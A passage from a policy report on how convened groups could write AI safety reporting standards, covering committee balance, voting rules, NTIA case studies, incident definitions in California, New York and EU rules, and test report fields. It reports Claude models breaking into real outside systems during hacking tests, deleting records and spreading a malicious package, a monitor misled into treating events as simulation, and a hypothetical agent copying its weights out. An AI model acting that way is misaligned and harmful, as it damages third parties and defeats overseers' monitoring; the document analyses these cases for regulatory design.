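| Security agencies | Current threats, and which details would help an attacker | Early access to results and tight limits on publication |
| Users of the reports | Which decisions the reports have to support, and by when | Short, comparable reports that arrive in time |

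The people who use the reports are the easiest participants to forget. They include the officials who receive reports in Brussels and Sacramento, and companies deciding whether to rely on a model. Developers can explain how much work a field takes to fill in, but the group needs users to find out whether anyone would miss that field if it were dropped.

Security agencies are awkward members of a drafting group because an official may know from classified sources that publishing a certain detail would be dangerous, but be unable to explain why. Other members then have to accept the objection on trust or ignore it. The convener could ask someone outside the agency who has a security clearance to review the evidence and tell the group only whether the objection is sound. Standards bodies pose a milder problem, since they may care more about who maintains the text than about what it says. They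 could advise on procedure without having a vote.

### Balance

Standards organisations have tried to balance their committees for more than a century. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the idea to the International Association for Testing Materials, which decided in 1898 that its technical committees should have nearly equal numbers of producers and consumers.

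Under ANSI's traditional test, no interest category may make up more than a third of a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority of a committee that writes any other standard. Developers could argue that the looser limit applies here, since a reporting standard does not specify how safe a model has to be. The convener should therefore write the one-third limit into the group's charter before drafting begins.

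On a committee of 24, the one-third limit is eight seats. If each of the eight categories had three seats, large and small developers would together have six. But if the convener filled both developer categories to the limit, developers would hold 16 seats, enough to pass a text by a two-thirds vote even if everyone else opposed it. ANSI forbids creating categories to get around the limit. The simplest safeguard is to apply the limit to all developers together and reserve some of their seats for small and open-weight firms.

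Numerical limits have critics. Baron and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of balance. In 2019 ISO told its national members not to use quotas, arguing that technical sectors differ too much for a general rule. It still expects committees to guard against dominance. ISO's argument is weaker for a single process on one subject, where the convener can look at who is affected and set a limit to match.

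The European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act would fail both of ANSI's limits if its business members counted as one category. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and put the corporate share at 55%, including consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, in figures the group put to the European Commission (2025). That is about 79 people from business and 13 from civil society. The Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the discussions.

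A headcount is only rough evidence of capture, because 79 people from different companies don't all want the same thing. Responsibility is a more serious problem. The Commission told the campaign group that it was not responsible for the process or its outcome. The European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into the group's complaint, found that position hard to reconcile with recent case law. A regulator that convenes the process itself could hardly deny responsibility for it.

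### Money and token seats

Seats on a committee are of little use to people who lack the resources to attend. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) examined civil society's part in the same European standards work. Most of the experts consulted for it saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required.

If a working group meets for an hour a week and each meeting takes two hours to prepare for, each participant spends about 150 hours a year on it. Following four such groups takes 600 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. A large company can split the groups among a team, but a nonprofit with one AI specialist may have to choose one group and miss the rest.

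US policy discourages financial barriers to taking part in standards work but does not remove them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) bars "undue financial barriers" to participation. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's federal policy on standards (OMB, 2020), tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of participating have kept out small firms and public interest groups. It also notes that many agencies already give standards work direct financial support. A convener could therefore fund participants who need it, and should pay for their staff time as well as travel.

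A nonprofit that relies on the convener's money to take part may hesitate to criticise the convener, and relying on a developer's money is a worse problem. Paying a fixed sum at the start, which nobody can withdraw because of what the recipient says, would help. If developers contribute, they should pay into a common fund and have no say in who receives the money.

Members should also disclose who pays them. ANSI normally classifies members, including consultants, by the interests of their employer or sponsor, and requires them to disclose funding that might change the classification. In AI, that would matter for a professor who gets free computing from a developer, or a testing company whose largest customer is a developer. Members who disclose such ties need not be excluded. Baron's research centre receives money from Qualcomm, which has a large stake in technical standards, and Baron's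 article on balance acknowledges this on its first page. Readers can allow for that and still learn from the history in the article. Disclosure is less useful when a member hopes to get a job at a developer next year.

The handling of objections from nonprofits is a better test of whether organisers have included nonprofits for show than the number of seats they hold. ANSI requires committees to tell each objector in writing what they did about the objection and why. Committees must also report unresolved objections to all voting members, who can then change their votes. A convener could publish the written replies. Another test is whether the text could pass if every nonprofit stayed away. Token participation also weakens the case for private standards. Mueller (2026) defends them as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, but has in mind standards from open, multistakeholder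 processes.

### Five ways to decide

Unanimity requires every member to agree. This gives the smallest group the most protection, but it also lets one stubborn member block any decision.

For US standards policy, OMB defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. The group has to consider comments and objections through a fair and open process. OMB sets no percentage, but ANSI gives an example in which more than half the members must cast a vote and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve. Under that rule, if a category with eight seats on a committee of 24 voted against a text, the other 16 members could still pass it, since they are exactly two-thirds of the votes. If one of those 16 abstained, the text would fail with 15 votes out of 23, or 65%.

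The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should reach it. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, which draws fewer complaints about taste than asking whether everyone likes it. Objectors give their reasons and the group responds. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered an objection and has good grounds for going ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus, though the objector can appeal. Members sometimes hum for or against a proposal to show the chair roughly where the group stands and to start a discussion, but the hum isn't meant to settle the question.

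It is hard to sway an IETF meeting by packing it with supporters, because reasons matter more than numbers. Resnick imagines 100 people supporting a protocol while a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. He also imagines an objector who recruits 100 colleagues to repeat a point the group has already answered. They can't explain their position, so the chair may go ahead. A chair with this power could have ignored the 230 recruits in the steel conduit case.

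Rough consensus depends on a chair with good technical judgement, and it suits questions that have technical answers. A group could use it to agree on a sensible method for counting testers' hours. It is less likely to settle whether the public should see an alarming result. People who understand the facts equally well can still want different things, so a chair who declared an objection answered would be taking a side.

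Independent chairs could instead write the text after hearing from everyone, as the experts leading the EU code did. Nobody can veto a sentence, and a few authors usually write more clearly than a committee. But the other participants can only comment, whatever their title, so the outcome depends heavily on who appoints the chairs and who meets them privately.

Finally, the regulator can hear the group's advice and then decide for itself. The public then knows who is responsible, and the process can't deadlock. But members may stop trying to persuade each other and lobby the regulator instead. Requiring the regulator to explain in writing every departure from the group's advice would make lobbying less rewarding.

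### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose every member can block the text, and each does so with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each member:

| Members | Chance that the text survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

For a group of 100 to have an even chance that no one blocks, each member would have to block less than 0.7% of the time. Under ANSI's two-thirds rule, seven of the same 20 people would have to object to stop the text. If each person independently objected 5% of the time, that would happen about once in 30,000 votes.

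Real objections are not independent. Members of a category have similar interests, trade associations coordinate their members, and one person's objection alerts others to the same flaw. Suppose the 100 members belong to eight camps, and each camp acts as one and has a 5% chance of blocking. The text now has a 66% chance of passing. But if it threatens one camp's interests and that camp has a 50% chance of blocking it, the chance of passing falls to 35%. A convener should therefore worry less about the size of the group than about whether any camp would prefer to have no text. Clustering also makes the two-thirds rule less safe, because seven allies among 20 voters may object together and block the text.

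The calculation also assumes that the text never changes. In practice, drafters ask objectors what would satisfy them and revise the text, so it can pass in a much larger group than the calculation suggests. But this gives members a reason to object to things they could accept, because an objection can win them a concession.

Resnick warns about two kinds of bad bargain. In one, a tired minority gives up its objection even though nobody has answered it. In the other, which he calls "horse-trading", two members each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, so both flaws stay in the text. For example, developers might accept a field on testers' hours if nonprofits stopped asking about abandoned tests, and the report would then omit something its readers needed.

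### The facial recognition talks

In December 2013, NTIA announced a process to develop a code of conduct on facial recognition. Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but it would be enforceable. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official record, lists eleven meetings from February 2014 to 11 June 2015.

Five days after the last of these, nine privacy advocates withdrew. They said in a joint statement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) that in many contexts companies should use facial recognition only on people who had chosen to allow it. According to the advocates, industry participants could not agree on any concrete scenario in which a company should need permission, and would not even accept that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

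NetChoice, an industry trade association, saw more common ground. In a news story republished by Consumer Watchdog (2015), it said agreement was possible on transparency, notice, data security and people's control over the sharing of their facial recognition data, but it did not list permission to identify someone in the first place.

Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, blamed the trade associations in particular. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said most leading companies already waited for customers to turn facial recognition on, while their associations defended a weaker position. An association often has to protect its least willing member. If Bedoya was right, a convener should give developers' seats to companies and limit associations to commenting.

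The talks went on without the advocates, and in June 2016 what NTIA calls "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus on a set of best practices. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said commercial interests had dominated the process and pointed out that the text mostly "encouraged" companies to "consider" issues. The Federation was hardly neutral, having walked out a year earlier, but a company could follow such wording without changing anything. NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps produced a code in 2013, but few members of the group that wrote it agreed to adopt it, according to the National Law Review.

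When the advocates left, they lost their influence over the text and damaged its credibility, but they also removed the main obstacle to agreement among those who stayed. A charter could prevent this by stating that once an entire interest category has left, nobody can declare consensus and the unsettled questions go to the regulator.

### The software components talks

In 2018 NTIA convened a process on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, organisations with good SBOMs can quickly check whether they use that component.

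NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) describes the process. Anyone could attend the first meeting, in July 2018, in Washington or online. The meeting led to four working groups. One worked on what an SBOM should look like, another collected uses for it, and another reviewed existing formats. The fourth ran a trial with makers of medical devices and the hospitals that used them. Each group had two or three volunteer chairs and met every week or two, and newcomers could join as the work went on. The whole community met every three or four months to review progress. NTIA coordinated the groups, and the participants wrote the documents.

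On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM. NTIA based a first version on the participants' work and allowed 15 days for public comment. It received about 88 comments, interviewed 32 federal officials and published the final version on 12 July.

The 2021 format has seven data fields:

- the supplier of a component
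- the component's name
- its version
- any other identifiers
- how it relates to the rest of the software
- who compiled the information
- when they compiled it

It also covers practices, such as how to mark what a supplier does not know. NTIA accepted all three competing file formats because they could exchange the core information.

The format has lasted, with revisions. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, replaced the earlier version in July 2026. It adds ten elements, including a digital signature, and keeps the core principles. The EU now requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. In the US, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a January memo, allows agencies to require an SBOM from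 suppliers but does not oblige them to.

### What differed

NTIA convened both processes, so the convener does not explain the difference. The subject probably explains much of it. A company can list the components in its software without changing what it sells, whereas a rule about asking permission would have limited what companies could do with people's faces. The SBOM group also had members who wanted the result for their own use, such as hospitals, which need to know what is in the medical devices they buy. People walking past a camera are not usually customers of the company that runs it, and they have much less bargaining power than hospitals.

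*When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016) offers a legal explanation for the weak results of NTIA's privacy talks. Companies bargain seriously when the law will impose something worse if they don't. The United States had little federal law on data privacy, so a company that refused to agree carried on as before. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation made a similar point when she left the talks, calling the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept any constraint on their business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*, 2015).

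This can't be the whole explanation, because the SBOM talks also began without a general federal requirement, and the executive order came three years later. The legal default seems to matter most when an agreement would require companies to give up something they value.

The two groups also worked differently. NTIA (2022) reports that participants in its SBOM process agreed on definitions early, settled on a basic version and tested it in health care, with the motto "crawl, then walk, then run". The facial recognition group had draft definitions on its agenda in June 2014 and again in March 2016. The dispute over permission may have caused some of that delay, since it is hard to agree on definitions when each one helps one side.

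The two processes also differed in who made the final decision. The SBOM participants developed the ideas, but NTIA decided what went into the federal minimum. No member could veto its decision, and the supporters of each file format could accept it because their format stayed in use. In the facial recognition talks, nobody had the authority to settle the question of permission when the group could not.

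Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. But much of an AI test report resembles an SBOM, because it records who ran the test, for how long, with which tools and on which version of the model. A group could draft those fields by rough consensus and try them on a few real reports. A duty to publish bad results is more like the question of permission, because it could reduce a developer's sales or delay a release. On such questions, the convener should announce at the start that its own version will apply if the group has not agreed by a fixed date. The EU AI Office could credibly make that threat within the limits of the AI Act, but the US testing centre at NIST could not, because it has no power to impose its own version.

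## Agreeing what counts as a test result, an incident and a near miss

The group that set the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) agreed on its definitions early, and a group writing a standard for AI safety reports should do the same. Agreement will be harder for this group because each definition has a drawback for someone. If "incident" includes break-ins that injured nobody, a developer may have several a year to report and explain to its customers, but if the word covers only deaths and disasters, the developer may never have to report one.

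The definition also determines what a published total means. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed. The first summary could well list none, even though Anthropic's Claude models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during four security tests in 2026.

Even the total of four depends on what is counted. One of the Claude models attacked the same company in four separate runs of a test, so there were seven runs in all, and a malicious package from one of them ran on 15 outside machines. A reporting standard has to specify whether to count events, runs or victims, because each gives a different total.

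### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, they are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in "death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
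- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only deception can qualify without any harm, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

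A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

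New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), has essentially the same definition and the same 24-hour rule, but replaces the 15-day deadline with 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

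Both states considered broader definitions, but late changes removed events in which something had gone badly wrong and nobody had yet been injured. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the Californian bill. In New York, an earlier State Senate print of the bill used the term "safety incident", which included the escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt. The statute the governor signed still took this approach, according to the National Law Review, and the 2026 amendment then replaced it with California's wording.

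### The European code

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The code takes this term from the AI Act, which lists four outcomes that an AI system can lead to directly or indirectly: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

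The deadlines depend on the type of incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, gives them as follows:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
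| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer has longer to report a death than a hack, presumably because a hack may still be spreading. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can combine several similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports may understate the number of incidents.

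The two state laws do not define a near miss, but the code defines it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A developer may mention them as part of a pattern when it reports a serious incident, and a near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report, the main safety document that each signatory gives the AI Office.

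### Two voluntary schemes

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, separate from its framework for the code of conduct for AI developers. It has 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The framework sets no deadline for reports and doesn't specify who should receive them, because the OECD wrote it for any government or organisation that wants to run a reporting scheme.

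A commentary on the OECD's AI policy website suggests that such schemes could flag security incidents and handle them through a parallel process. It adds that the two processes must have a clear route between them, because it may not be obvious at first whether a safety failure has exposed a security flaw.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is newer and narrower. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, shortly after the first disclosures of AI agents breaking out of tests. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would report an event if an AI system did any of the following:

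- accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to describe their repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data. Government agencies could observe but would have no control.

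### The Claude break-ins under each definition

The four break-ins make a good test case because they were plainly serious and physically injured nobody. Each began as a hacking exercise in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's machine. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes what followed:

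- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then used credentials from one of the 15 machines that installed the package to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it realised that they were real.
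- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on Thursday 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, except one it could not reach, and published its account on 30 July. It found the Opus 4.6 incident in August. The table shows how each text would apply to the three incidents found in July, with deadlines counted from 24 July.

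| Text | Reportable? | To whom | By when | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services, if it qualified | 8 August, if it qualified | "injury" |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | No | Office within the Department of Financial Services, if it qualified | 27 July, if it qualified | "injury" |
| EU code | Probably | AI Office and possibly national authorities | 29 July | "serious" |
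| OECD framework | Yes where data was lost, otherwise perhaps only a hazard | Whoever runs the scheme | No deadline | "harm" |
| SAFE draft, for a member | Yes | SAFE, and the affected organisations | 30 July for SAFE, the others as soon as possible | "authorization" |

The break-ins resemble a catastrophic risk under the state laws in one respect, since a model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But they don't meet the definition, because they caused far less than $1 billion in damage and hurt nobody. California officials reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face breach. The break-ins could otherwise count as an incident only if the model had been deceptive, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

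Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have noticed the break-ins. One type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as a simulation. Anthropic also found weak evidence that what the model wrote did not always match its internal state. A determined official might call that deception. The exemption for tests would not settle the question, because the exercise was designed to elicit hacking, not deceit.

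A definition that depends on what a model believed is hard to apply. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. By then almost any reporting deadline would have passed. The SAFE draft avoids this problem by making intent irrelevant. Under the wording Axios quotes, a member would have to report the event even if its model mistook real systems for a simulation.

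Making the misconfiguration part of the definition would also be a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a rule about failed containment would miss that case. A rule about unauthorised access would cover both.

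The European answer is only "probably" because the code and the AI Act don't quite match. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's list of serious incidents does not include such breaches, and under the code the Act's definition prevails. Deleting a company's records might be serious harm to property, and copying user data might breach EU data protection law. The research model's break-in is harder to classify. Kodama and Chen quote an exception in the Act for models used in research before they reach the market, which might exclude that model altogether, although the code covers development before release. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face breach, so at least one developer treated a similar event as worth reporting to the EU.

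All these deadlines run from discovery, so they matter less than they seem to. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. The earliest of the other three happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days is small compared with these delays. A standard should therefore define what a developer must check and how often, as well as what it must report. The EU code makes a start by asking signatories to check sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, but the Claude break-ins were in Anthropic's own test transcripts, not in any of those sources.

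### A shelved model and a blocked escape

Suppose a developer finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and decides never to release the model. The finding is not an incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it doesn't trigger a public report, because that duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model. California and New York also ask large developers for regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, so the finding might reach officials if staff were using the model. In Europe, the developer would have to send the AI Office a Model Report only by the time it put the model on the market. There would be no unauthorised access for SAFE to record, and the OECD might call the finding a hazard.

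The only scheme that clearly covers the shelved model is an agreement among the developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* lists "capabilities of concern" as one of its categories. The Future of Life Institute (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories but found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. So the developer's competitors might learn about the virus before any government did. Rewording "incident" would not fix this neatly, because the developer has only a test result. The fix needs a rule that requires a report when the test is finished, whatever happens to the model.

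Suppose an AI agent inside a company starts copying its own weights to an outside server, and a monitor stops it. In California and New York, the event is reportable only if the agent deceived its developer, for example by falsifying a log, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, it depends on how far the agent got. The code's definition of exfiltration includes "access or transfer" of the weights, so opening the files without permission could be enough to trigger the five-day reporting deadline. If the monitor blocked the agent before it opened them, the event was a near miss. The OECD would treat it as a hazard, and SAFE's members might have to report it, depending on which near misses the final text includes.

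### Completed tests, thresholds, versions and changes

The laws cover tests in much less detail than incidents. None of them defines a *completed test*. The EU code calls for all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and the developer decides what is relevant. California and New York ask large developers for summaries. New York's statute as signed required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, according to the National Law Review, but the amended transparency provisions call for summaries instead.

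Test results vary from run to run. If each run of a test has an even chance of looking reassuring, a developer that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. It could report that run as the completed test and describe the others as trials. To prevent this, a standard could define a test as starting when the tester first scores an output, and require developers to list every test they started, with a reason for any they abandoned. Developers can have good reasons for abandoning tests. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, and under this rule it would only have to report that and give its reason. The standard should also distinguish between a task, a single attempt at it (a run) and the whole set of tasks (an evaluation), since "we ran 1,000 tests" could refer to any of them.

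A *threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to do something, such as adding safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own thresholds, and the EU code lets each signatory set its own risk tiers. Participants in a joint process need to agree on when a model has crossed a threshold, but they need not adopt the same thresholds, since that would amount to writing a safety standard.

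Suppose a developer's threshold is success on 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and its model completes eight out of 50, or 16%. That is below the threshold, but with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%. One developer would report that its model had not crossed the threshold, while a more cautious one with the same result would report that it might have. The simplest solution is to allow three answers: crossed, not crossed and unable to rule it out. The group would then have to agree on how much certainty "not crossed" requires, and developers will want less certainty than independent testers will.

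Participants would also have to agree on what counts as a *new version*. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but each developer explains in its own published framework how it decides what is substantial. Under the EU code, one model can have many versions, with different tools, training or safeguards. Risk assessments generally cover these versions together, including the most advanced ones, those with few safeguards and those in wide use.

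This is sensible for risk assessment but can confuse readers of test results. The Claude models in the break-ins ran without the cyber safeguards in customers' versions, and one was an early version of a model that Anthropic later changed. A report that gave only the name "Claude Opus 4.6" could mislead readers about both the safeguards and the version. A workable rule is that any change to the weights, tools or safeguards creates a new version for identifying test results, but only a *material change* requires new tests.

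The EU code has the fullest account of material change. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, serious incidents or near misses with a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before putting the changed version on the market.

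People could still disagree about what "materially" covers. A group could agree on a list of changes that always count, such as letting a model act on the internet for the first time. It could also choose a short set of tests and count any large change in the scores as material. A list is easier to check but will miss changes that nobody foresaw, while the tests cost money each time. The code requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, which limits the damage from a wrong judgement. A developer can skip this update if, for instance, the model has not changed.

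### Broad or narrow?

The case for broad definitions is that near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, but do much less harm. An agency that waits for disasters has little to learn from until it is too late. All four Claude break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. If somebody had noticed and reported the open internet access in January, whether before or after it led to harm, Anthropic and its partner might have closed the connection before April. Yet Kolt and colleagues found in 2024 that existing incident databases recorded tangible harms and left out near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) avoids that gap by defining incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm.

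Advocates of narrow definitions reply that almost anything could have caused harm. Anthropic's own search shows how many cases a broad definition could cover. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. A closer review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. A rule that made every sign of unexpected internet access reportable would come close to requiring Anthropic to send all 9.2 million transcripts to a regulator.

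The Frontier Model Forum (2026) would keep near misses and early warning signs out of formal reporting and leave them to voluntary exchanges among developers and with governments. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so its preference is unsurprising. But it has a good point about penalties, because a developer that can be fined $1 million for a missing report needs to know exactly what the law covers.

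Supporters of near-miss reporting often cite aviation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) gives NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example. Under that system, US aviation regulators normally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but SAFE has no such safe harbour, according to Axios. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. That may be true, but agreeing with a draft is easier than reporting one's own embarrassing incident, particularly if a customer's lawyers might later obtain the report.

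Most of the disagreement disappears if different events require different amounts of reporting. A tiered scheme might look like this:

| Tier | What belongs in it | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Serious harm, unauthorised entry to an outside system, or model weights leaving secure storage | A short notice within days, then a full report |
| Near miss | An event that only the last working safeguard, or luck, kept out of the urgent tier | One page within a month |
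| Routine | Attempts that ordinary safeguards blocked | Totals every quarter |

The Claude break-ins would be urgent and the blocked escape would be a near miss. If the near-miss tier produced 1,000 reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, the work would take roughly half of one person's working year, which an agency could manage. The shelved model would not appear in the table, because its developer would report it as a test result.

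Developers and the regulator will disagree about which tier a borderline event belongs in, and a developer will usually prefer the lower one. The standard can make it harder to classify events too low by defining tiers by facts that others can check, such as whether a model entered somebody else's system, rather than by judgements about intent or how bad things might have become. A developer that is unsure should send the urgent notice and let the regulator downgrade it.

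A convened group can agree on the facts that every report should record: who was harmed, whose systems the model entered, whether it deceived anyone, where the weights went, and when the developer first suspected a problem. Officials in California, New York and the EU could then apply their own definitions to the same report, and anyone comparing their totals could see which events each had left out. The group can't rewrite the state laws, and California's annual review of definitions covers only which developers and models count as "frontier", not what counts as an incident.

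## Agreeing the format of a test report

Once a group has agreed when a test counts as completed, it has to decide what the developer must report. A reader should be able to tell from the report alone what the model had to do, how hard the testers tried and how far to trust the score. Ten fields cover most of this for a single test.

| Field | What the developer enters | What can go wrong without it |
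|---|---|---|
| Model version | An exact identifier for the weights, and the dates of the test | Readers apply the result to the wrong model |
| What the test measures | The ability, the harm it could lead to, and a sample task | A quiz about viruses passes for a test of laboratory skill |
| Tasks and attempts | How many tasks, how many attempts at each, and the successes on each | Developers pick the most flattering way to count |
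| Tools and effort | The software, time, computing budget and human help the model had | A weak test looks like a weak model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on and which were off | A refusal looks like inability |
| Human baseline | How people did on the same tasks, and who they were | Nobody knows whether 60% is alarming |
| Uncertainty | The range of plausible true scores, and the method behind it | Luck looks like progress |
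| Threshold | The level that would trigger action, and whether the model crossed it | The developer moves the line after seeing the score |
| Who ran the test | The testers, their employer and who paid them | Readers can't allow for conflicts of interest |
| Known faults | Anything that made the test easier or harder than intended | A flawed result passes for a clean one |

The safeguards field helps readers avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that scores zero on questions about nerve agents may have declined to answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that developers who only report tests with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around the safeguards. Developers should normally turn safeguards off when testing ability, and can measure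 how well the safeguards work in a separate test.

The fields for attempts and uncertainty need the most care, because two honest developers can fill them in very differently.

### Counting attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.8^10), and so about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One developer could report a success rate of 20% and another 89% for models of equal ability, and an official comparing the two would think the second model far more dangerous.

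Whether it is more useful to report the success rate for a single attempt or within ten attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can often try again easily and knows at once whether an attack has worked, so success within ten attempts is a fair measure. Someone trying to make a pathogen could lose weeks on each failure and might not be able to tell which of ten sets of instructions was right, so the rate for a single attempt is closer to the real risk.

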